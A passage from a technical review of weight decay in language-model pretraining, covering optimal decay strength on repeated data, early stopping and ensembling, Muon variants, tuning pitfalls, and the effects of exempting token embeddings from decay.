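| Step size $\eta$ | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Passes over the data | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Weight decay $\lambda$ | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Shrinkage per step, $\eta\lambda$ | 0.24% | 0.48% | 0.32% | 0.32% |

The best weight decay for the two largest models is about 30 times the usual value. Part of the increase between 300 and 600 million parameters only makes up for the smaller step size, since the shrinkage per step went down. With these settings the loss fell steadily with size, close to the curve $3.43 + 0.05/N^{1.02}$ for $N$ billion parameters. Kim and colleagues compare this to regression theory, in which larger models can do worse without a penalty but not with the best penalty.

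So on repeated text, weight decay reduces overfitting, as textbooks say a penalty does. But the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism. A decay of 3.2 lowers the bound on each weight from 10 to 0.31, but it also raises the effective step size in any layer whose output doesn't depend on the scale of its weights.

Training can instead be stopped early. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained transformers on 10 to 100 million tokens and found that validation loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes, with larger models reaching the minimum earlier. Averaging the outputs of independently trained models reduced the subsequent rise in loss and made the best stopping time later. In the simplified model they analyse, the error that grows late in training is the part that differs between models, and averaging $E$ models divides it by $E$.

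Kim and colleagues observed the same for weight decay. The best ensembles used models with less decay and more passes than the best single model. Choosing the settings for the ensemble rather than for a single model lowered the estimated loss of an infinitely large ensemble from 3.34 to 3.27. Averaging seems to partly replace both kinds of regularisation, so each model in an ensemble needs less of either, and the best decay for a single model is a poor guide to the best decay for an ensemble.

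Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) report in *Muown* that Muon's behaviour at scale is also sensitive to the strength of weight decay, and that without decay the spectral norms of the weight matrices drift upwards during training. They trace the drift to the matrices' row norms. Their variant of Muon controls these norms directly, which stops the drift and makes the choice of decay strength less critical.

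It is also easy to misjudge decay strength when comparing methods. *Tune the Baseline First* (November 2026) examines a Muon schedule that lowers the decay coefficient during training. Most of the schedule's apparent gain over constant decay came from unequal tuning, but a small real advantage remained and grew with model size.

Exempting some weights from decay can affect how well a model adapts after pretraining. The OLMo 2 language models apply decay to every weight except the token embeddings, the table of vectors that represents each token, because exempting them made training more stable. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (November 2026) finds that these embeddings grow, which lowers their effective learning rate. Among OLMo 2's public checkpoints, those trained for longer had higher loss after a fixed amount of training to adapt to a new embedding table. Pretraining runs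 of the same architecture with and without the exemption confirmed that the exemption causes the growth.
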